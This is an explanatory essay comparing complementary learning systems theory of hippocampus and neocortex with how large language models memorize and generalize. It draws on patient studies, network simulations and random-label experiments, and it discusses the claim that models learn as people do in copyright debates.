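# Memorization and generalization in large models, compared with the brain's two learning systems

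## What complementary learning systems theory says and why it is applied to AI models

According to complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, mammals learn and remember using two brain systems, one fast and one slow. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, stores single episodes after one or a few exposures. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, changes a little with each experience and over months and years extracts what many experiences have in common. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, built the theory from the memory loss of patients with hippocampal damage and the behaviour of small artificial neural networks. Those networks could learn general structure very well, but they could also lose much of what they had learned when trained on something new.

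Chatbots such as ChatGPT now run on much larger networks of the same broad family. Developers train these large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and a common defence of the practice is that models learn as people do. That defence depends on an account of how people learn, and CLS theory provides one detailed enough to compare with how a model learns.

### Networks, weights and training

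A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives a simple example with only two weights. A company wants to predict sales from advertising and starts with a blind guess, sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. A training program compares the formula's predictions with past sales and adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, until the formula becomes, for example, sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. A modern language model has billions of weights, which start out random.

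For a language model the thing to predict is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. After Dickens's "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a good model gives a high probability to "foolishness". During training the program might take a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", check how probable the model made "people" after "There are few", and nudge the weights so that "people" becomes likelier. It does the same for each later token, then for other texts. Each nudge follows one rule:

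new weight = old weight − ε × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

The constant ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and developers keep it small. After training ends, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Developers can fine-tune the finished model by training it further, for example on medical records.

What a user types goes into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. The first GPT model, from 2018, had room for 512 tokens, and the Copyright Office cites a model with room for ten million. If someone pastes in a lease and asks about the deposit, the model answers from the lease without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The lease is not available in a new conversation unless the user or the surrounding software supplies it again.

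Developers train models to generalize, which means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. The sales formula generalizes if it forecasts next month well. Overfitting is the opposite. If the sales model has fifty adjustable numbers and only twelve months of data, training can make it fit every month exactly, including the one when the warehouse flooded, and its forecast is then poor.

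A model has memorized a training text when a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text can be recovered from the model. Extraction means getting the model to output the text, for instance by giving it the opening of a chapter to continue. In an example reported by the U.S. Copyright Office, researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent after "Colorless", and every later word more than 90 percent. The meaning of the earlier words wouldn't lead anyone to expect "furiously", so the high probability most likely comes from the famous sentence itself. The same model also writes sensible replies to questions that nobody has asked before. One network can both memorize and generalize, and a model may hold some texts nearly verbatim without overfitting as a whole.

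### Two systems in one brain

The medical evidence behind CLS theory begins with a patient known as H.M., whom William Scoville and Brenda Milner described in 1957. A surgeon had removed large parts of his hippocampal system on both sides. Afterward, he could hardly form memories of new events, and he had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

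Experimenters destroyed the hippocampal system of some rats within a day of an experience, and those rats later performed no better than chance. Rats that had the same operation after a longer delay did much better, although their memories were older. Simple fading cannot explain this result, so something must happen to a memory while the hippocampus is still there. This process is called consolidation, the gradual building of lasting neocortical memory from hippocampal memory.

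According to McClelland and colleagues, an experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there, too little for one event to leave a memory that a person could recall. Meanwhile, the hippocampus stores a compressed version of the pattern by making large changes to its own connections. Later, a reminder, a quiet moment or sleep reactivates the stored version. This reactivation, called replay, brings back the pattern in the neocortex and changes the connections there a little further. They describe the hippocampus as "the teacher of the neocortical processing system".

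One example is a viewer who hears Neil Armstrong's words from the moon during a family party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If replay keeps bringing back the words in different settings, the neocortex eventually stores only the words. It also stores the birthday only if the replays included it.

Memories end up in the neocortex, but the brain first stores them in the hippocampus, and the transfer can take years. McClelland and colleagues used artificial networks that have no second store to explain why the brain doesn't write memories directly to the neocortex.

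### What the penguin did to the robin

The psychologist David Rumelhart had trained this network in 1990 on simple facts about plants and animals. Its input was a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and the correct output was every true completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". The activity of a layer of eight units between input and output served as the network's internal description of each concept. Each concept had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that a robin is more like a canary than like an oak.

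McClelland and colleagues trained the network again, with 500 sweeps through the facts in mixed order. After 25 sweeps the internal descriptions were a jumble, with the oak grouped beside the canary. By 200 sweeps plants had separated from animals, and by 500 the trees, flowers, birds and fish had formed separate groups. Robins and canaries call for nearly the same answers, so the small corrections pushed their descriptions together. The researchers then added a sparrow, teaching the network only what a sparrow is, still mixed in with the old facts. The network generalized to the other questions about sparrows, answering correctly wherever the robin and the canary agreed, because similar things share weights.

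Shared weights also cause a problem, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989 with a standard memory test. People first learn word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list with the same first words and new partners, such as locomotive–banana. After mastering the second list, they have forgotten some of the first but still recall more than half of it. A network trained in the same way lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item of the second one right. This loss of old knowledge when a network trains only on new material is called catastrophic interference. French (1999) wrote more generally in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that humans forget old patterns gradually and don't need to see them again to keep them.

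Word lists are arbitrary, however, and knowledge about animals is not. So McClelland and colleagues took the trained network and taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. They did it in two ways, with the same learning rate each time:

- In focused training, they presented the penguin facts over and over, with nothing else.
- In interleaved training, they added the penguin facts to the old set and went on presenting everything together.

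As the penguin lessons went on, they tracked the network's error on the 15 old facts about what living things can do.

Focused training taught the network the penguin facts much faster but damaged its existing knowledge. The network began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish also happen to swim and not fly, but its answers about birds became far worse. With interleaved training, the network learned the penguin facts slowly but eventually got them right, with at most a slight disruption to its existing knowledge along the way.

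The cause is in the weights that lead to the output "fly", which earlier training on robins and canaries had strengthened. Each penguin example trains the network to turn "fly" off, and because birds share many of these weights, this weakens the robin's answer too. In interleaved training, the next robin example strengthens the weights again. The contradictory changes cancel, leaving those that distinguish penguins from other birds. Some weights also run from the relation "can", which every concept uses, and that would explain why even the plants were affected.

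This is a tiny network with hand-picked facts, and the damage was milder than in the word-list case. The argument for slow learning, though, does not rest on penguins. Suppose one connection has to track an average, such as how often two features occur together, and each experience supplies one noisy sample *x*. A simple rule for the weight *w* is:

new *w* = old *w* + ε × (*x* − old *w*)

With a learning rate of ε = 1, the weight equals the latest sample, and earlier samples have no effect. With ε = 0.1, the latest sample counts for 10 percent, the one before it for 9 percent, and the one before that for 8.1 percent, which makes the estimate about as accurate as a plain average of 19 samples. With ε = 0.01, it is about as accurate as an average of 199. Estimating a stable environment accurately therefore requires a small ε, but remembering a recent event requires a large one, so no single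 value does both. Learning slowly also helps networks with several layers, because the best change to one weight depends on all the others, and large simultaneous changes undo one another.

### Why slow learning needs a fast store

Interleaving works only if the earlier examples are still available. Rumelhart's network had them because a researcher kept the full list of facts and presented it repeatedly. An animal has no such list, and many things worth learning happen to it only once. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of a brush with a lion at a watering hole. The survivor needs to avoid that place from then on. Yet if a slow network learns about the lion through large weight changes, it may damage what it has already learned about harmless animals. A separate store solves both problems. It records the episode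 immediately, so that the memory can guide behaviour, and later replays it among other experiences, so that the slow network can learn from interleaved examples.

Several researchers reduced catastrophic interference in a single network by making different items activate fewer units in common. French pointed out in 1991 that a network also generalizes less between items that share fewer weights, so it could no longer apply what it had learned about robins to sparrows. McClelland and colleagues took this tradeoff as a reason for two memory stores with opposite designs. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns and generalizes. The hippocampus relies on pattern separation, which means storing similar experiences as clearly different activity patterns so that they do not interfere. The hippocampus would not be enough alone, because its capacity is limited and separated patterns hide what the experiences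 share.

Complementary learning systems theory makes an indirect argument about the brain. Simulations show that a certain kind of learner would benefit from having two stores, and studies of patients show that people have something that fits the description. That the neocortex is this kind of learner is a further claim, and the original paper calls its account provisional. The paper does cite some suggestive evidence from living brains, though only from a personal communication. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich reported that highly repetitive movements blur the distinctions between neurons in the sensory cortex and lead to a breakdown of coordination, which varied, interleaved exercises can correct. Later versions of the theory also make the division less strict, allowing the hippocampus some generalization and the neocortex some fast learning.

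### The comparison with language models

Engineers applied the theory early. R&D World quoted Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that the company's network for playing video games such as *Space Invaders* kept recent episodes of play in a memory buffer "akin to the hippocampus" and replayed them in mixed order. The forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described is still a problem, and *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) addresses it by combining a network that generalizes with one that stores patterns.

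*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the usual mapping for language models, in which the weights correspond to the neocortex, in-context learning to the hippocampus, and fine-tuning to consolidation. It calls the two architectures "strikingly similar". *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, says more cautiously that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems too, "in a sense". *EVAF* (2026), a method for moving selected material into a language model's weights, borrows the two-store design but expressly disclaims any match with the hippocampus or the cortex. Borrowing the design is not evidence that the machine learns as a person does, so each part of the mapping needs its own evidence.

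| Part | In the brain, according to CLS theory | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | The neocortex, through small changes over many experiences | The weights, through small steps over a vast body of text |
| Fast store | The hippocampus, which holds an episode for days to years | The context window, which holds new text for one conversation |
| Replay | The hippocampus reactivates old episodes among new experience | Developers mix old data with new when they train |
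| Word-for-word record | Little survives; common structure outlasts detail | The weights can hold some passages nearly verbatim |

The slow learner looks like the best match for language models, but that match is also the least reliable as independent evidence. Benjamin, Beyer and colleagues (2026) note in *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* that today's language models, like Rumelhart's network, progress from broad categories to fine ones. But McClelland and colleagues based their account of the neocortex on artificial networks, so the resemblance mainly shows that language models descend from the same kind of network.

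A model's context window takes in new information quickly, as the hippocampus does in the theory, but that information does not enter the weights unless someone arranges further training. Without that training, the lease in the earlier example will not be consolidated the way the brain consolidates memories during sleep. Replay also differs, because a developer has to run it on the model using a stored dataset, whereas in the theory the brain replays its own memories.

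Writers and publishers care most about word-for-word memory. The 1995 theory predicts that people usually lose the odd, one-off details of an episode, because hippocampal traces decay before slow consolidation can preserve them. McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, add that even the hippocampus holds reduced descriptions of cortical activity, not complete copies. But the neocortex can learn arbitrary material met only once if replay brings it back often enough. A poem learned by heart is an everyday example. So people and a model that can output a page of a novel probably differ in how much they memorize and under what conditions, and measurement can settle whether they do.

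These comparisons bear on the equivalence argument, the claim that training deserves the same moral or legal treatment as human reading because models learn as people do. Developers' wording leans towards this argument. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that the main phase of training serves to "teach the model the broad foundations of language", and Google told it that the finished model contains no copy of the training data. Publishers dispute Google's claim about copies, and courts are now reaching their own conclusions.

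CLS theory can test the factual half of the argument, that models learn as people do. The argument also needs a reason why a given similarity or difference should matter. Suppose the neocortex and a language model follow quite different learning rules. A novelist whose chapter a model can reproduce for any user would have the same complaint whichever rule the model used. The strength of her case could plausibly depend on how much of the chapter the model reproduces and for how many people. The learning rule matters only if someone can explain how it affects her or her readers.

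## How the hippocampus and neocortex share the work

Neuroscientists know the wiring of the hippocampus in some detail, mostly from studies of rats and mice, and this wiring partly explains how a brain can record an event after a single exposure.

### Storing one event and getting it back

When an animal meets a lion at a watering hole, the active areas of its neocortex send signals to the entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus whose activity serves as a compressed description of the scene. Many of the signals then go to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. In rodents, according to Kumaran and colleagues, about 200,000 entorhinal cells send signals to about a million cells there. Strong inhibition allows only 0.5 to 1 percent of those million cells to be active at a time, compared with 7 to 10 percent of cells in the entorhinal cortex. Researchers call a code with so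 few active cells sparse.

Sparse codes reduce the overlap between memories. If two random patterns each use 1 percent of the cells, on average only 1 percent of the cells in one pattern also belong to the other. The dentate gyrus can also reduce the overlap between patterns that start out alike, which is called pattern separation, because each of its cells responds only when several particular input cells are active together. A toy version, adapted from Kumaran and colleagues, has five input cells and ten output cells, one for every possible pair of inputs. Suppose Monday's visit to the watering hole activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and Tuesday's activates 2, 3 and 4, so the visits share two of their three input cells. Monday's visit activates the output cells for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and Tuesday's activates those for 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, so the visits share only one of their three output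 cells.

The active dentate cells determine which cells in the next region, CA3, will represent the memory. Each dentate cell connects very strongly to about 15 CA3 cells, more or less at random. During the experience, the active CA3 cells strengthen their connections with one another. If the same trees later reactivate some of these cells, the strengthened connections switch on the rest, which neuroscientists call pattern completion. Signals then travel through another region, CA1, back to the entorhinal cortex and the neocortex, and the animal remembers the lion.

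A scene that resembles an old one could either bring back the old memory or start a new one. In one model of CA3, if a new input overlaps a stored pattern enough, CA3 moves towards the stored pattern. If the overlap is low, the dentate gyrus recruits a new set of cells. Incomplete cues need less overlap than distorted ones to bring back a memory, which fits the common experience of recalling a whole evening from one song.

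### Do human cells keep memories apart?

Much of the direct evidence for this account comes from rodents. In people, the usual method is brain scanning. When someone sees the same picture twice, the brain's response is weaker the second time. *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* describes an experiment that used this effect. When the second picture was only similar to the first, such as a different image of an apple, the response recovered in the area containing the dentate gyrus and CA3, as though the picture were new, but not in CA1. However, a scanner measures blood flow around many cells, so it cannot show what any single cell does.

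Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and researchers can then record from single cells. In *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, Quian Quiroga (2020) drew on such recordings to reject pattern separation as a principle of human memory. The best-known cells in these recordings are "concept cells", which respond to one person or place in almost any form. A concept cell for Jennifer Aniston might respond to different photographs of her and to her written or spoken name.

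Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, tested whether such cells respond differently in different episodes. In each session they chose two familiar people, or sometimes places, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the patient travelled to the Iguazu waterfalls and met the actor Jackie Chan. Patients learned the stories and then recalled them aloud. The team recorded 737 units, meaning single cells or small clusters, in the hippocampus and neighbouring amygdala of nine patients. While patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded to a particular person or place, and 32 of these responded equally in both stories. None of the other 704 distinguished between the stories. Using all the recorded activity, a computer program identified which person a story featured 84 percent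 of the time, but identified which story it was only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

The researchers think that people remember an episode through a combination of cell groups. One group stands for Jackie Chan and another for a waterfall, and neither changes its response from one episode to the next. Two memories would then differ in their combination of groups, although the groups would overlap freely.

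There are reasons for caution. If 1 percent of cells took part in each story's memory, a sample of 704 would contain about seven for any one story, even if all came from the relevant part of the hippocampus. Some came from the amygdala, and the electrodes could not show which part of the hippocampus the others came from. The patients were also already familiar with the people in the stories. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, another recording study, gives the main reply to the argument from concept cells, that these cells carry factual knowledge and not memories of episodes. In that study, patients saw new and repeated words, and a small number of cells responded differently to particular repeated words.

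*Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample of the three, with 3,506 neurons in 97 patients. The patients sometimes mistook a new picture for a similar one they had seen, but some cells responded differently to these falsely recognized pictures than to the truly familiar ones. This is good evidence that human cells can separate similar items, but it does not settle whether they separate two episodes about the same person, which Rey and colleagues tested.

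### Replay and the slow side

While a rat rests or sleeps, groups of cells in its hippocampus fire in short bursts called sharp-wave ripples. Some of these are place cells, each of which fires when the rat is at a particular spot. During a ripple, they fire in the order in which the rat passed those spots, but about 20 times faster. Kumaran and colleagues explain that this compression brings the firing of different cells close enough together in time to strengthen the connections between them, and lets the hippocampus repeat one event many times in a single sleep. Ripples also coincide with changes in neocortical activity. Disrupting ripples in rats impaired consolidation, so this replay probably helps form lasting memories.

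The neocortex, which receives these signals, uses overlapping codes. Researchers showed 92 pictures of objects to monkeys and people and compared the activity that each picture produced in a visual region of the temporal lobe. In both species, living things produced patterns similar to one another, as did lifeless things, and there were finer groupings such as faces and body parts. A study of rats in a water maze offers early evidence of the handover. Soon after training, the rats behaved as if they relied on individual past trials. After 28 days, their behaviour better fitted a summary of all the trials.

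In their 2016 update of CLS theory, Kumaran and colleagues argued that replay does more than mix new experiences with old ones. Rats replay some routes more than others, with a bias towards places where they found a reward, and they sometimes replay shortcuts they have never taken. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus can reweight experience to suit an animal's goals. Their example is a child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive one. If the neocortex learned from events in proportion to their frequency, the frightening encounter would have little effect. The hippocampus can increase that effect by replaying the encounter more often than its frequency warrants. They suggest that the same mechanism could do harm in post-traumatic stress disorder, where a single terrible event may come to dominate through runaway replay.

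### What patients lose

Semantic dementia is roughly the reverse of H.M.'s amnesia, in which he lost his recent memories but seemed to keep the old ones. The disease shrinks the front of the temporal lobes, an area of neocortex, and does much less damage to the hippocampus. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. A patient shown a picture of a swan may at first name it correctly, later call it a duck, then a bird, and finally an animal.

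CLS theory implies that patients with semantic dementia should remember last month better than their youth, and several studies have found this. *Grey and White Matter Correlates of Recent and Remote Autobiographical Memory Retrieval* compared 10 patients with semantic dementia, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 14 healthy older people. The semantic dementia patients remembered recent events about as well as the healthy group but distant ones significantly worse. The Alzheimer's patients did badly on both. *Remote Memory in Epilepsy*, a review of work on hippocampal and neocortical damage, similarly reports that hippocampal patients keep their old memories, while damage to the front and side of the temporal neocortex can cause the loss of distant events.

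However, the contrast is not clear-cut. *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* notes that other studies did not find the pattern. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past and Imagining the Future* reports disagreement about its cause. One possibility is that recent memories survive because they contain more sensory detail, which patients can still use. The scans in the comparison with Alzheimer's disease also don't fit well with a simple transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, because they linked the condition of the hippocampus to recall from both periods of life.

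Teaching new words to patients with semantic dementia shows more directly how people learn when they have to rely mainly on the hippocampus. One patient in an earlier study learned to name 20 pictures over three weeks, but did much worse when the researchers put the same pictures on different sheets in a different order. Hoffman, Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia*, tried to make learning less rigid in three patients. For three weeks the patients practised naming 50 objects they had been unable to name, 25 in a fixed order and 25 in an order that changed daily. The patient with the most severe dementia retained nothing. The other two later remembered more words from the changing lists, although the difference was statistically reliable in only one.

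Those two patients then practised more words, some with three different photographs of each object and some with the same photograph three times. Both named new examples of an object better after training on several photographs. But one of them also began to use the learned names for similar-looking objects, and in a few cases the new name replaced a correct one she had used before. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that varied practice moves learning from the hippocampus towards what remains of the semantic system. They also allow a simpler explanation, in which each photograph left its own trace in the hippocampus and a new picture only had to resemble one of those photographs. The study had too few patients to tell which explanation is right, but it does show the problems people can have when they learn specific examples without the means to generalize from them.

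### Memories that never leave the hippocampus

H.M. himself was a difficult case for the standard account, in which an old memory no longer needs the hippocampus. His old memories had survived as facts about his life. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reports that he knew he had had a birthday party years before his operation but could not say where it took place or who attended.

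Later studies of patients with hippocampal damage support the same conclusion. These patients can give their home address or the name of their school, but according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, most researchers now accept that they have trouble recalling any event vividly, however old. The review also cites a minority who still hold that the hippocampus is not critical for old memories.

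In 1997, Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed an alternative called multiple trace theory, in which each act of recall leaves a new trace in both the hippocampus and the neocortex, and the details of an event depend on the hippocampus for life. Studies of fear in rodents support both theories. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) describes rats that still showed fear in the place where they had been shocked, even when experimenters damaged the hippocampus more than seven days after the shock. But in other work, switching off cells in the hippocampal region CA1 with light impaired memories more than six months old.

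Kumaran and colleagues accept that specific details may depend on the hippocampus and surrounding regions for as long as a person remembers them. This makes CLS theory consistent with the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the brain would leave some memories dependent on the hippocampus if replay can teach the neocortex anything.

### The teacher, the student and the notebook

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that transferring everything to the neocortex would make it worse at prediction. They built a model from three small networks: a "teacher" that stands for the environment, a "student" for the neocortex, and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues had instead used "teacher" for the hippocampus.

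The teacher takes 100 input numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results and then adds random noise:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + noise

The student has the same form as the teacher, but its 100 weights start at zero and it has to learn the teacher's weights. The notebook has 2,000 units that can be on or off. For each experience, which is one set of inputs and its output, the notebook switches on a random 5 percent of its units and links them to the student's activity in a single step. Random sparse patterns overlap little, so this is another example of pattern separation. The researchers stored 100 experiences. In each round of replay, the notebook reactivated 100 experiences drawn at random from these, with repeats, and the student adjusted its weights slightly to reduce its error on them.

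They ran the model at three levels of predictability, measured by the signal-to-noise ratio. In the first run the teacher had no noise, so the ratio was infinite. In the second the ratio was 4, and the inputs accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the output. In the third it was 0.05, and the inputs accounted for less than 5 percent.

At all three levels, the notebook recalled the stored experiences accurately from the beginning but predicted the output for new inputs poorly, because a new set of 100 numbers is almost never close to a stored one. The student gradually learned to reproduce the stored experiences too. With the noiseless teacher, each round of replay also improved its predictions for new inputs. With a ratio of 4, the predictions improved for a while and then worsened, because the student had begun to fit the noise in the 100 stored experiences. In the noisiest environment,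 replay made the predictions worse almost from the start.

One weight is enough to show why. The following is an illustration and not one of the simulations. Suppose the teacher's true weight is 1 and the student's weight starts at 0. Because the stored experiences contain noise, the weight that fits them perfectly is 1 + n, where n is a random error that averages zero and whose square averages s. Replay moves the student's weight from 0 towards 1 + n. Let x be the fraction of that distance still unlearned, so that x is 1 before any replay and 0 after unlimited replay. The student's weight is then (1 − x)(1 + n). Its distance from the true value is x − (1 − x)n, and the average square of that distance is

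error = x² + s(1 − x)²

The x² comes from what the student has yet to learn, and s(1 − x)² from the noise it has already absorbed. The error is smallest when x = s/(1 + s), and its value there is also s/(1 + s). The noise s is 1 divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which gives these figures for the three environments:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise s | Best unlearned fraction x | Error at that point | Error after unlimited replay |
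|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |

Before any replay, the error is 1 in every row. If each replay closes a tenth of the remaining distance, the student in the middle row should stop after about 15 replays, and the student in the bottom row should stop before finishing one. If the bottom-row student continues indefinitely, its error will be 20 times what it was before any replay.

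The loss in the middle row looks small, but an example with a single weight understates the danger of overfitting. A student with 100 weights has just enough to fit 100 experiences exactly, and doing so can require very large changes to some weights. Sun and colleagues found that overfitting was worst when the number of stored experiences equalled the number of weights. A notebook also helped most in that case, provided that replay stopped in time.

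They propose that the brain regulates consolidation in this way, moving into the neocortex only what helps it predict. They imagine a girl spending a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should take in reliable facts, such as that birds fly and fresh strawberries taste sweet. The match between her father's shirt and the strawberries is a coincidence, so it can stay in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. On this view, consolidation depends on how predictable something is, not how detailed or frequent it is. The link between Paris and France is arbitrary, but it never varies, so it should consolidate fully.

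Removing the notebook at different times made the model reproduce several patterns that clinicians see after hippocampal damage. The model kept predictable material if it was old enough but lost unpredictable material of any age.

A brain would need some way of knowing when to stop transferring memories to the neocortex. In the simulations, holding back 10 to 20 percent of the memories as a test set worked well, as did estimating predictability from how fast the student first learned. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain reserves memories for testing, and they do not identify the biological mechanism. No one yet knows how to measure the predictability of an ordinary experience, so the match with past patient studies is suggestive at best. The student is also much simpler than a neocortex. Some artificial networks generalize well even though they fit noisy data perfectly, and some begin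 to generalize only long after fitting their training data. Complete transfer can therefore be harmful in the model, but the simulations do not establish that it would be harmful in a brain.

### Statistics in the hippocampus, quick learning in the neocortex

The notebook in this model only records, but a real hippocampus also seems to help people generalize. Someone who sees a woman walking a spotted dog in the morning and a man walking the same dog in the evening may guess that the two people live together, without ever seeing them together. Psychologists test this by teaching people pairs of objects, A with B and B with C, and then asking how A relates to C. People can make this inference within one session, and the hippocampus takes part.

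Kumaran and colleagues explained this in their 2016 update without giving up pattern separation. They proposed that the hippocampus keeps the memories of the two pairs separate, but that the output of one memory can return to the hippocampus as a new cue. Thinking of the woman reactivates the memory of the dog, which then reactivates the memory of the man. Other researchers think that the hippocampus stores a merged memory from the start, and Kumaran and colleagues concede that the experiments so far do not clearly favour either view.

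In 2017, Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed a model in which part of the hippocampus itself learns statistical regularities. In the model, a route through the dentate gyrus and CA3 stores single episodes in separate patterns. A second route, directly between the entorhinal cortex and CA1, learns in smaller steps and uses overlapping patterns, so things that often occur together come to be represented by some of the same cells. In effect, the hippocampus contains a small version of the division that CLS theory draws between it and the neocortex. Singh and Schapiro (2026) review the model and the evidence since in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*.

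The main test of the model uses statistical learning. Volunteers watch a long stream of shapes or listen to tones without knowing that some always follow others, and within minutes they usually begin to find the regular pairs familiar. In two studies, patients with amnesia performed at or near chance on such tests. Another patient, whose damage was confined to the dentate gyrus, succeeded, as the model would predict if the direct route supports this learning.

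This evidence has weak points. The studies with amnesic patients tested them only after the stream had ended, so they may have learned the pairs and then forgotten them. Brain scans of people listening to streams of syllables have mostly implicated regions other than the hippocampus. Amnesic patients also keep part of their ability to learn new categories, as *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* notes, so the hippocampus is not the only region that supports quick learning of this kind.

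The two systems may also share a learning rule. Most models of the hippocampus strengthen the connection between two cells whenever they fire together. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting the hebbian mistake*, point out that this rule keeps changing connections after a memory is good enough, and the extra changes damage other memories. In their model, a direct signal from the entorhinal cortex reaches CA3 about five milliseconds before the signal that passes through the dentate gyrus. The difference between the two resulting patterns serves as an error signal, and CA3 learns only until that difference disappears. The model learned faster and held more memories than their earlier version. It is a simulation, but if the real hippocampus works like this, it learns by correcting errors, as language models do in training and the neocortex is theorized to do.

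The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which rats learned where to dig for food in an arena. A flavour in the start box, such as banana, indicated the correct spot. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and locations. They could then learn two new pairs in the same arena from one exposure each, and these memories survived when surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar arena. The hippocampus was still necessary during learning, since damaging it just beforehand severely impaired learning.

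McClelland reproduced the effect in 2013 with the kind of network that he and his colleagues had once trained on penguins. After the network had learned about animals, he taught it about a new one. It learned quickly about a bird that flies, without disrupting what it had already learned, but learning about a bird that swims and cannot fly was slow and again required interleaving with the old facts. The learning rate was equally small in both cases, but the weights changed much more when the new fact fitted the network's existing knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory so that the neocortex's learning speed depends on prior knowledge.

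The hippocampus and neocortex don't divide neatly into one system for episodes and another for statistics. They differ by degree in how fast they learn and how much their memories overlap. Singh and Schapiro place the learners on a scale of speed. The dentate route stores an event at once, the direct route to CA1 picks up regularities over minutes or hours, and the neocortex takes days to years, although the rats in the familiar arena show how much prior knowledge can shorten that. Some episodes may never fully transfer to the neocortex. Learning speed and overlap are also the properties to look for in a language model, whose weights have to hold both general knowledge and memorized passages.

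## Memorized and general knowledge inside one set of weights

An ordinary language model has no part designed to act as a hippocampus. All its weights change by the same rule during training, and none are set aside for single passages. A division between memorized and general knowledge could still develop on its own, as the grouping of plants and animals did in Rumelhart's network. If it did, researchers should be able to damage one kind of knowledge and spare the other, as happens in some patients with brain damage.

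### One network can do both jobs

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training picture a random label and then trained a network as usual. The pictures came from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. One frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. No rule connects the pictures with the labels, so a network can get the training set right only by memorizing the label of each picture.

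A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly labelled training pictures but 9.78 percent on new ones, about what guessing among ten categories would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it reached 100 percent in training and got about 86 percent of new pictures right. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95 percent of the random labels.

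The researchers also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still learned every training label, true or false, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single network can therefore both learn a general pattern and memorize the exceptions to it.

This weakens any claim that the two jobs strictly need two systems. It doesn't contradict the penguin experiment, though, because Zhang's networks went through the whole training set many times. They never had to learn from one exposure or keep old knowledge without being trained on the old examples again.

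The result also troubled statisticians, who had usually explained generalization by saying that a model too simple to memorize its data had to find the pattern. These networks clearly could memorize their data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle.

### Why a good learner may have to memorize

Good learners may need to memorize some of their data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that many image and text datasets have a "long tail" of many rare kinds that together make up much of the data. If only one photograph in a set of animal pictures shows a hoatzin, a South American bird that looks unlike the other birds in the set, a learner cannot work out the label "bird" from the remaining pictures and has to memorize it.

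Whether memorizing the label of a single hoatzin photograph helps depends on how common hoatzins are. If they make up about one in *n* of all photographs, another will probably turn up among the next *n*, and the memorized label will help. If the picture is an outlier that will never recur, the label is useless. The learner can't tell from one picture which case applies. In Feldman's basic model, memorizing an outlier does no harm and ignoring a hoatzin loses accuracy, so the best policy is to memorize every picture that appears only once. If the set contains mislabelled pictures, the learner will have to memorize some of those too.

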